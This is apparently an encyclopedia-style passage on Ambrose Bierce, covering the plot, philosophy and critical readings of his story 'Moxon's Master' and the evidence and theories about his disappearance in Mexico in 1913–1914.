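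Walking home in the rain, the narrator decides that Moxon is right about machines and goes back to hear more. He opens the workshop door and sees Moxon playing chess by candlelight against a squat figure in a red fez, with shoulders like a gorilla's. Its slow, stiff arm movements convince him that it is an automaton. Moxon calls checkmate and steps behind his chair. The figure begins to whir and shake, then lunges across the table and seizes Moxon by the throat. The candle goes out. In a white flash, the narrator sees the figure strangling Moxon with a look of "tranquil and profound thought" on its painted face.

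The narrator wakes in a hospital three days later. Haley, a metalworker who was the only other person Moxon allowed into the workshop, says that he carried the narrator out of the burning house and that lightning probably started the fire. The narrator says that the automaton murdered Moxon. When Haley asks whether he knows that, the narrator replies that he saw it happen. He ends his story, many years later, by saying that he would "answer less confidently" if asked today.

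#### Moxon's argument

Moxon starts with a dictionary definition of a machine as any instrument or organization that applies power or produces a desired effect. A man fits that definition, he says, and a man thinks, "or thinks he thinks", which is nearly Bierce's own joke about the brain. If the definition is sound, some machines can think, but it does not follow that machines built by people can. The narrator objects that he means "something that man has made and controls". "When it does not control him," Moxon replies, and abruptly goes to look out of the window. He then apologizes and says plainly that he believes a machine thinks about the work it is doing. Bierce never explains the remark about control, which could be a debating point or a sign that Moxon is afraid of what is in the next room.

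When the narrator asks what a machine thinks with if it has no brain, Moxon asks the same about plants. He describes a vine in his garden that grew toward a stake and changed direction each time he moved the stake, until it grew toward a tree and climbed that instead. He has also read of a eucalyptus root that followed a drainpipe to a gap, grew along a wall to a hole, and rejoined the pipe on the other side. These are good examples of something without a brain adjusting to obstacles, but they do not prove that plants are conscious, as Moxon claims. A root that just grows faster where there is more moisture would take much the same path.

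Moxon's next example is weaker. He says that we call it reason when soldiers form lines and instinct when geese fly in a V, but have no word for what atoms do when they form a crystal. He concludes that the atoms must be cooperating intelligently. But the narrator's inability to explain crystals is no evidence that atoms are intelligent. Soldiers can choose to break ranks or form a square, while atoms forming a crystal show no sign of choosing. If every regular pattern counted as thought, the word would mean very little.

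Moxon then states his belief in panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind or feeling. He adds that matter absorbs some of a person's intelligence and purpose when that person makes it into a machine, and that a more complex machine absorbs more. He does not argue for this or explain how it would happen. Panpsychism alone would not show that a machine can feel, because a machine made of feeling atoms might still have no feelings of its own. In 1890 the philosopher William James had raised this difficulty about combining small minds into larger ones. But the idea of absorption suits the plot, since a machine that took on its maker's intelligence might take on his temper too.

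Finally, Moxon cites the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who defined life as a combination of varied changes "in correspondence with external coexistences and sequences". The definition comes from Spencer's *The Principles of Biology*, according to Library of America. Moxon says that every part of it applies to a working machine. This is true of some machines, such as a chess player that answers its opponent's moves, but a clock ticking in an empty room hardly responds to events outside itself. Spencer was also defining life, and something can be alive without thinking. A reader could just as reasonably decide that a definition that includes steam engines is too broad.

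The narrator resists this until Moxon tells him that "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm". On the way home he repeats the phrase to himself and concludes that all things are conscious, because all things move and all motion is rhythmic. The reasoning is bad, since some rhythmic things may not be conscious even if all consciousness comes from rhythm. But he is so happy with it that he compares himself to Saul of Tarsus on the road to Damascus. He is much like the philosophers in "Abracadabra", who find wisdom in a word because someone keeps repeating it.

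Bierce therefore gives Moxon some serious ideas but a very poor convert, so it is hard to tell how much of the theory Bierce himself accepted. The contents of Volume IX of his Collected Works (1911) include the essays "The Passing of the Horse" and "A Benign Invention" but no title about thinking machines, and neither Rottensteiner nor later critics of the story quote a column on the subject. Bierce wrote millions of words of journalism, so such a column may still turn up.

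#### What killed Moxon?

Most readers have taken the automaton in "Moxon's Master" to be real. S. T. Joshi counts the story among the first to treat artificial intelligence seriously. Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855) already had an automaton that kills its maker, and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) warned that there was "no security" against machines becoming conscious, so Library of America is wrong to call Bierce's story almost certainly the first to suggest that such a machine could become sinister. Elise Bikker's thesis *Mind Over Matter* (2021), on thinking and speaking machines in nineteenth-century fiction, traces the subject back to E. T. A. Hoffmann's stories of the 1810s. Bierce's contribution was to put the philosophical argument and the killing in the same story, so that the death looks like evidence for the theory.

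The attack in "Moxon's Master" is weak evidence that the machine can think. Just before it, the narrator hears a whirring that reminds him of a mechanism that has escaped "some controlling part", as if a catch had slipped off a ratchet wheel. The machine may simply have broken, and the thoughtful look on its face is painted on.

Moxon's automaton may also have had someone inside it. Bierce's readers could have known about the Turk, a chess-playing figure in Turkish dress that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built for the Empress Maria Theresa in 1769 (Gaby Wood, *The true genius of automata*, 2023). A human chess master hid in its cabinet, followed the game using magnetic pieces and worked the figure's arm through a linkage. Moxon's automaton wears a fez, and its legs are out of sight because it sits on what seems to be a box. It also loses, and Edgar Allan Poe had argued in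 an essay exposing the Turk that a pure machine would always win.

Everett Bleiler argued in the journal *Extrapolation* in 1985 that the machine was a fake. According to Rottensteiner, Bleiler proposed that Moxon's mistress was hiding inside it and strangled Moxon with its powerful hands during a lovers' quarrel. This would explain the scratches and the joke about gloves. Bleiler also supposed that the narrator had been drinking, although nobody in the story drinks anything. There is little more support for the woman, who exists only in the narrator's guesses.

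Rottensteiner agreed that the automaton was a fake but thought Haley was inside it. In his reading, Haley is Moxon's lover, who grows jealous of the young visitor, kills Moxon and burns the house. This needs no extra characters, and it explains why Haley was there to rescue the narrator and why he wants to know what the narrator saw. The text gives much less support for the love affair, which Rottensteiner infers partly by reading Moxon's talk of soldiers and crystals as a disguised proposition. He also argues that "master" in the title means a master craftsman, Haley. If the story first ran as "A Night at Moxon's", readers of the *Examiner* did not have that clue.

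Daniel Canty (1996), in *The Meaning of "Moxon's Master"*, suggested that there was no murder. In his reading, Moxon wanted to win the argument, so he left the doors unlocked, played a sham game with Haley inside the figure and pretended to be strangled. Then lightning struck and killed him. The narrator briefly suspects a trick when he wonders whether Moxon's talk was only meant to prepare him for an exhibition. Moxon also plays carelessly, as he might if the game did not matter. But Moxon could not have counted on the narrator coming back, and a rehearsed trick does not account well for the blood on Moxon's cheek earlier that evening. Canty thinks his version explains Haley's "haggard look" at the hospital, but in the story Haley is smiling.

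Library of America reports that these theories have not won much support. The science fiction writer Damon Knight parodied them by accusing Moxon's brother's dentist, on the ground that Bierce suspiciously fails to mention either man. The possibility of a hidden operator should be taken more seriously than that, because Haley's question and the narrator's last line give readers reason to consider it, but there is little evidence for any particular motive.

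Canty also saw the lightning as the blow of an avenging God and concluded that Bierce "argued against the Machine in favor of God and Man". Bierce's views on religion do not rule this out, since an unbeliever can use divine punishment as a convention of horror fiction. But nobody in the story mentions God's judgment, and the lightning is only Haley's guess about the fire, which he may have had his own reasons for offering. The reading is even less likely given Bierce's dictionary, in which he attributed accidents to natural law and thought no better of the human brain than of the inventor's machinery.

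## Mexico and the disappearance, 1913–1914

Bierce finished editing his Collected Works in 1912 and wrote little afterwards. The next year he planned a trip to Mexico, which was then fighting a civil war. General Victoriano Huerta had seized the presidency in February 1913 in a coup that ended with the murder of the elected president, Francisco Madero. Rebels who called themselves Constitutionalists took up arms against Huerta, and by late 1913 their most successful general, Pancho Villa, was driving the federal army out of the northern state of Chihuahua.

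### The farewell letters

In January 1913 Bierce gave his daughter Helen his plot in a California cemetery and told her he did not want to be buried there. In September, according to Library of America, he assigned the copyrights in the Collected Works to Carrie Christiansen, his secretary and companion.

Bierce also began saying goodbye in his letters. On September 10 he wrote to Lora Bierce, his nephew's wife, whom biographers usually call his niece, that he was probably going to South America but would go to Mexico first if the United States had "a row" with it. Three days later he told the journalist Josephine McCrackin that he had "a pretty definite purpose" in Mexico that he could not yet disclose. On September 29 he wrote to S. O. Howes, who had compiled a book of his essays, that he would look for a chance to cross the border "and be shot or hanged". That letter was one of thirteen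 to Howes that sold at auction in New York in 2013, according to The Ambrose Bierce Site's *Ambrose Bierce Disappearance*.

Bierce wrote the most famous of these letters to Lora on October 1, the day before he left Washington. If she heard that he had been "stood up against a Mexican stone wall and shot to rags", he wrote, she should know that he thought it a pretty good way to die, better than old age, disease or a fall down the cellar stairs. He added, "To be a Gringo in Mexico—ah, that is euthanasia!" The letter shows that he accepted the risk of being killed. It is weaker evidence that he wanted to die, since he was still making plans for South America five weeks later.

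### From Washington to Laredo

Bierce spent much of October touring his old Civil War battlefields, from Shiloh to Kennesaw Mountain. At seventy-one he hiked as much as fifteen miles a day, according to *My Hunt For Ambrose Bierce* (2007) by Leon Day, an amateur historian from Texas who spent years investigating the disappearance.

An asthma attack delayed Bierce in New Orleans, where a reporter found him dressed entirely in black. Bierce said he was going to Mexico because he liked fighting and wanted to see it. He also doubted that Americans there were as oppressed as they claimed. He meant to cross the country diagonally on horseback, sail to South America and go over the Andes. He sent Lora the clipping and warned her not to believe everything in the newspapers, because "I had to tell them *something*".

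After a week in San Antonio, Bierce reached Laredo, on the Texas border, on November 6. Huerta's men held the town across the river, and a guard kept Americans off the bridge. Lora received two letters marked Laredo, November 6. Bierce explained in the second that he had written the first in San Antonio the day before, expecting to mail it from Laredo, but had absent-mindedly posted it before leaving. Up to this point, his letters and the New Orleans interview document the journey well.

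### The evidence from Mexico

Villa captured Juárez, across the river from El Paso, on November 16, which gave the rebels a border crossing where reporters were welcome. According to Day, Bierce then took a train to El Paso and got press credentials from the rebels. No surviving letter describes the crossing. Helen wrote twenty years later that he had sent her a short note from Juárez, but she contradicted herself about other parts of the story, including what happened to a trunk he had left in Laredo.

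Bierce is supposed to have watched Villa defeat the federal army at Tierra Blanca, in the sand dunes south of Juárez, and he may have, but nobody has produced good evidence that he did. He could have got there in time, since the battle began on November 23, a week after Juárez fell and more than two weeks after he arrived in Laredo. But some accounts date his crossing to November 26, when the fighting was over, and several of them put him at the battle anyway. Day accepts that Bierce saw the battle but thinks the postcards Bierce sent Christiansen after it, now at Yale, may have come from El Paso.

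The evidence for late December is better. Christiansen summarized in a notebook a letter, now lost, that Bierce sent from the city of Chihuahua, about 200 miles south of the border. According to her summary, Bierce had ridden four miles to mail it. He mentioned the hard journey from Juárez, the cold nights, the refugees and the trains taking troops out of the city every day. He expected to leave the next day for Ojinaga, a border town where part of Huerta's army had taken refuge. Library of America dates the letter to December 26, Day to December 16, and Joe Nickell (2021), in *Incredible Vanishings and the Case of Ambrose Bierce*, to December 25.

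One letter from Bierce in Mexico survives, though many accounts treat this notebook as the only trace of him there. Day found the letter in the 1990s among Blanche Partington's papers at the University of California, Berkeley. Partington was a journalist whom Bierce had loved and, Day says, once asked to marry him. Joshi and Schultz printed the letter in their 2003 selection of his correspondence. Bierce headed it Chihuahua, December 26, 1913, and wrote it on ten small sheets of lined paper instead of his usual fine linen stationery.

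Most of the letter is a quarrel with Partington, who had accused Bierce of posing when he talked about retiring to the Andes. Bierce replies by ending their friendship. He mentions that he is traveling by way of Mexico and that the Andes may have to wait. In a postscript he complains that there is no mail service, and sometimes no train to carry anything to El Paso. Day prints the last sentence as "As to me, I leave here tomorrow for an unknown destination."

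Library of America thinks this is probably the letter Christiansen summarized. That is unlikely, because Bierce does not mention refugees, troop trains or a four-mile ride in it, or name Ojinaga. If Christiansen's date is right, he more likely wrote two letters that day. He may have told her where he was going but kept it from a woman he had just dismissed.

The Partington letter is good evidence that Bierce was alive in late December and wanted Partington to think he was in Chihuahua. It does not quite prove that he was there, since he describes nothing he could not have learned in Texas. The Ambrose Bierce Site gives his last letter a Chihuahua postmark, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the mails. Still, he was probably in Chihuahua, since two letters to different women place him there at about the same time, and one of them gives details of the road.

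Bierce's connection with Villa's army is less certain. Pope wrote in 1922 that he had attached himself to it unofficially, apparently relying on the letter in Christiansen's notebook, though she thought Helen had received it. The poet George Sterling, Bierce's former pupil, said that Bierce took part in the fighting, but no surviving letter supports this.

### The official inquiries

Christiansen began asking questions in March 1914, after about two months without a letter from Bierce. She wrote to Marion Letcher, the American consul in Chihuahua. Letcher answered that he knew about every American who came to the city, so Bierce could not have been there. This was overconfident, because Villa's army had occupied Chihuahua only in December and a consul could easily have missed one old man traveling with it.

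Newspapers did not learn that Bierce was missing until the fall. Vincent Starrett, a Chicago reporter, had called hoping to meet Bierce, and Christiansen let him print the story. The government then searched harder. According to Sterling, the War Department had every American consul in Mexico questioned, and officials asked American residents, visitors and prospectors for information, but they found nothing.

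General Hugh Scott of the US Army, who knew Villa, passed the question to Felix Sommerfeld, Villa's purchasing agent and at times a German spy. Scott does not seem to have reached a conclusion of his own. Sommerfeld reported to the biographer Carey McWilliams in a letter of May 1930 that Bierce had left Chihuahua "some time in Jan 1914 for the South". Day found the letter among McWilliams's papers. Friedrich Katz's *The Life and Times of Pancho Villa* (1998) is the usual authority for this last sighting in January.

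If Sommerfeld was right, Bierce did not die at Ojinaga, which lies to the northeast. But Sommerfeld gave his account sixteen years later, and he had worked for Villa, who had an interest in Bierce's leaving the city alive. Sommerfeld and Letcher also disagree about whether Bierce was ever in Chihuahua, and the Partington letter supports Sommerfeld on that point.

### Theories of his death

#### Villa's men

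In early 1919 several American newspapers reported that Villa's men had killed Bierce. The story came from George Weeks, an American who edited *Mexican Review*, a propaganda magazine for the government of Venustiano Carranza, by then Villa's enemy. Weeks's business manager, Edmundo Melero, claimed to have been friends with Bierce and produced a former sergeant as a witness. The sergeant said that in 1915 troops under Tomás Urbina, one of Villa's generals, had captured a mule train carrying ammunition to Carranza's forces near Icamole and shot the two men with it, a Mexican and an old American. He then identified Bierce from a photograph, but only after Melero had described Bierce to him. The *San Francisco Bulletin* sent a reporter, James Wilkins, to Mexico and ran much the same story in March 1920, after Melero had died.

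The date is the greatest difficulty with the story. Villa and Carranza were allies until late 1914, so the capture could not have happened much earlier, and Bierce, who had written constantly all his life, would have had to live in Mexico for a year or more without writing to anyone. Starrett rejected the story partly for this reason.

An earlier killing by Villa's army would avoid the problem. In 1930 the reporter Norman Walker told McWilliams he had heard that somebody shot Bierce in or south of Chihuahua early in 1914 because he knew too much about the army, but Walker could not remember who had told him. Villa denied ever meeting Bierce. The biographer Roy Morris, in *Who Killed Ambrose Bierce*, believes him, and argues that Villa could hardly have shot such a prominent journalist without some of the many reporters in his camp noticing. This is a good argument against a public execution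 on Villa's orders, but it is less persuasive against a quiet murder by a few soldiers or by bandits, which Sterling thought the most likely end because Bierce was carrying a lot of gold.

#### Sierra Mojada

According to local tradition in Sierra Mojada, a mining town in the Coahuila desert, Huerta's soldiers shot Bierce in the town cemetery in 1914. James Lienert, a Catholic priest, put up a gravestone for him there in 2004. Day favored a version told by Tex O'Reilly, an American soldier of fortune who had served with Villa's forces, though he calls the killing a lynching.

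The location makes sense because a traveler going south from Chihuahua toward Torreón, where the next big battle would take place, could turn east to reach the town. Some Americans were still living there, and Bierce had said that he wanted to see how Mexicans were treating them. Reporters at Torreón also met people who remembered a white-haired American with Villa's advance troops, but they had not seen him for about a month and could not name him. The main objection is that the theory depends on memory and hearsay. Day's friends went to the town to arrange to dig in the graveyard, but nobody has identified Bierce's remains there or anywhere else.

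#### Battle or illness

McWilliams first placed Bierce's death in the attack on Torreón but later settled on Ojinaga, which Villa captured on the night of January 10, 1914. Ojinaga is the natural guess because, according to Christiansen's notes, Bierce was about to leave for it. But casualties there were light, and both sides took care not to offend the United States. When a Californian serving with the rebels was wounded, they sent him through the federal lines under a flag of truce to American army doctors. Reporters and a film crew were also present. Day argues that somebody would have noticed if Bierce had been killed, wounded or sick there.

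Death from illness somewhere else is harder to rule out. Pope suggested it in 1922, and it does not require a conspiracy or secret execution. Bierce was seventy-one, had severe asthma and had just made a rough winter journey. A death in a village or beside a railway might have left no record that an American inquiry would find, but the lack of records also means there is no positive evidence for it.

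#### The Grand Canyon

The earliest known source for the idea that Bierce shot himself in the Grand Canyon is *Life of Ambrose Bierce* (1929) by Walter Neale, who had published the Collected Works. Neale said that Bierce had chosen a spot in the gorge about a year before he vanished, had shown him a photograph of it, and owned a German revolver for the purpose. He said the talk of Mexico was a cover. Nickell took up the theory in his 1987 dissertation, and Morris adopted it in his 1995 biography.

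Nickell supports Neale with the cemetery letter, an essay in which Bierce called suicide "always courageous", and a 1910 remark about wanting to lay his bones near the canyon. He also quotes the farewell letters, but two of his quotations look different in context. "My work is finished, and so am I" comes from a January 1913 letter to a mapmaker, in which Bierce explains that he no longer has a newspaper column to publicize the man's map. Bierce wrote of "the good, good darkness" when wishing Josephine McCrackin a long life and an easy death at the end of it, not to express a longing of his own.

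Nickell thinks the misdated Laredo letter shows Bierce laying a false trail, though Bierce corrected the date himself within a day. Nickell also suspects Christiansen was in on the plan, because the notes of the lost letter are in her handwriting. If so, she kept up the pretence for years, first writing to the consul and then corresponding with Starrett, who was checking the latest stories for her.

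The Partington letter is the strongest evidence against Neale, who believed that Bierce never entered Mexico and wrote before the letter was known. Nickell's 2021 article, adapted largely from a 2005 book, does not mention it. If Neale was right, Bierce must have written a long, angry letter to a former lover under a false address and changed his stationery to match. Bierce was capable of a hoax, but a simpler explanation is that he was in Chihuahua. He could still have killed himself later, in Mexico or back in the United States. Sterling, however, had heard that Bierce told a close friend he did not care to take his own life and would let the Mexicans do it for him.

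Bierce most likely died in northern Mexico in the first months of 1914. The surviving evidence does not show how.

### The mystery and his fame

In 1909 the English novelist Arnold Bennett described Bierce as having an "underground" reputation, enormous among a few admirers and nonexistent elsewhere. Bierce joked that he had been obscure for so long that he must be the most famous of authors. His disappearance put his name before newspaper readers who had never opened his books. McWilliams wrote, "Obscurity is obscurity, but disappearance is fame." The disappearance also changed how people read Bierce, because he had published stories about people who vanish. One of them, "Charles Ashmore's Trail", later circulated as a true report about an Indiana boy, until Nickell traced it to Bierce.

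The best-known novel about his fate is *The Old Gringo* (1985), by the Mexican writer Carlos Fuentes, which became a film with Gregory Peck four years later. Fuentes said it grew out of his admiration for Bierce and for *Tales of Soldiers and Civilians*. In the novel, an old American crosses the border to die and joins a general in Villa's army, who eventually shoots him. Fuentes turns the joke in Bierce's letter to Lora into a settled plan and omits his idea of crossing the Andes.
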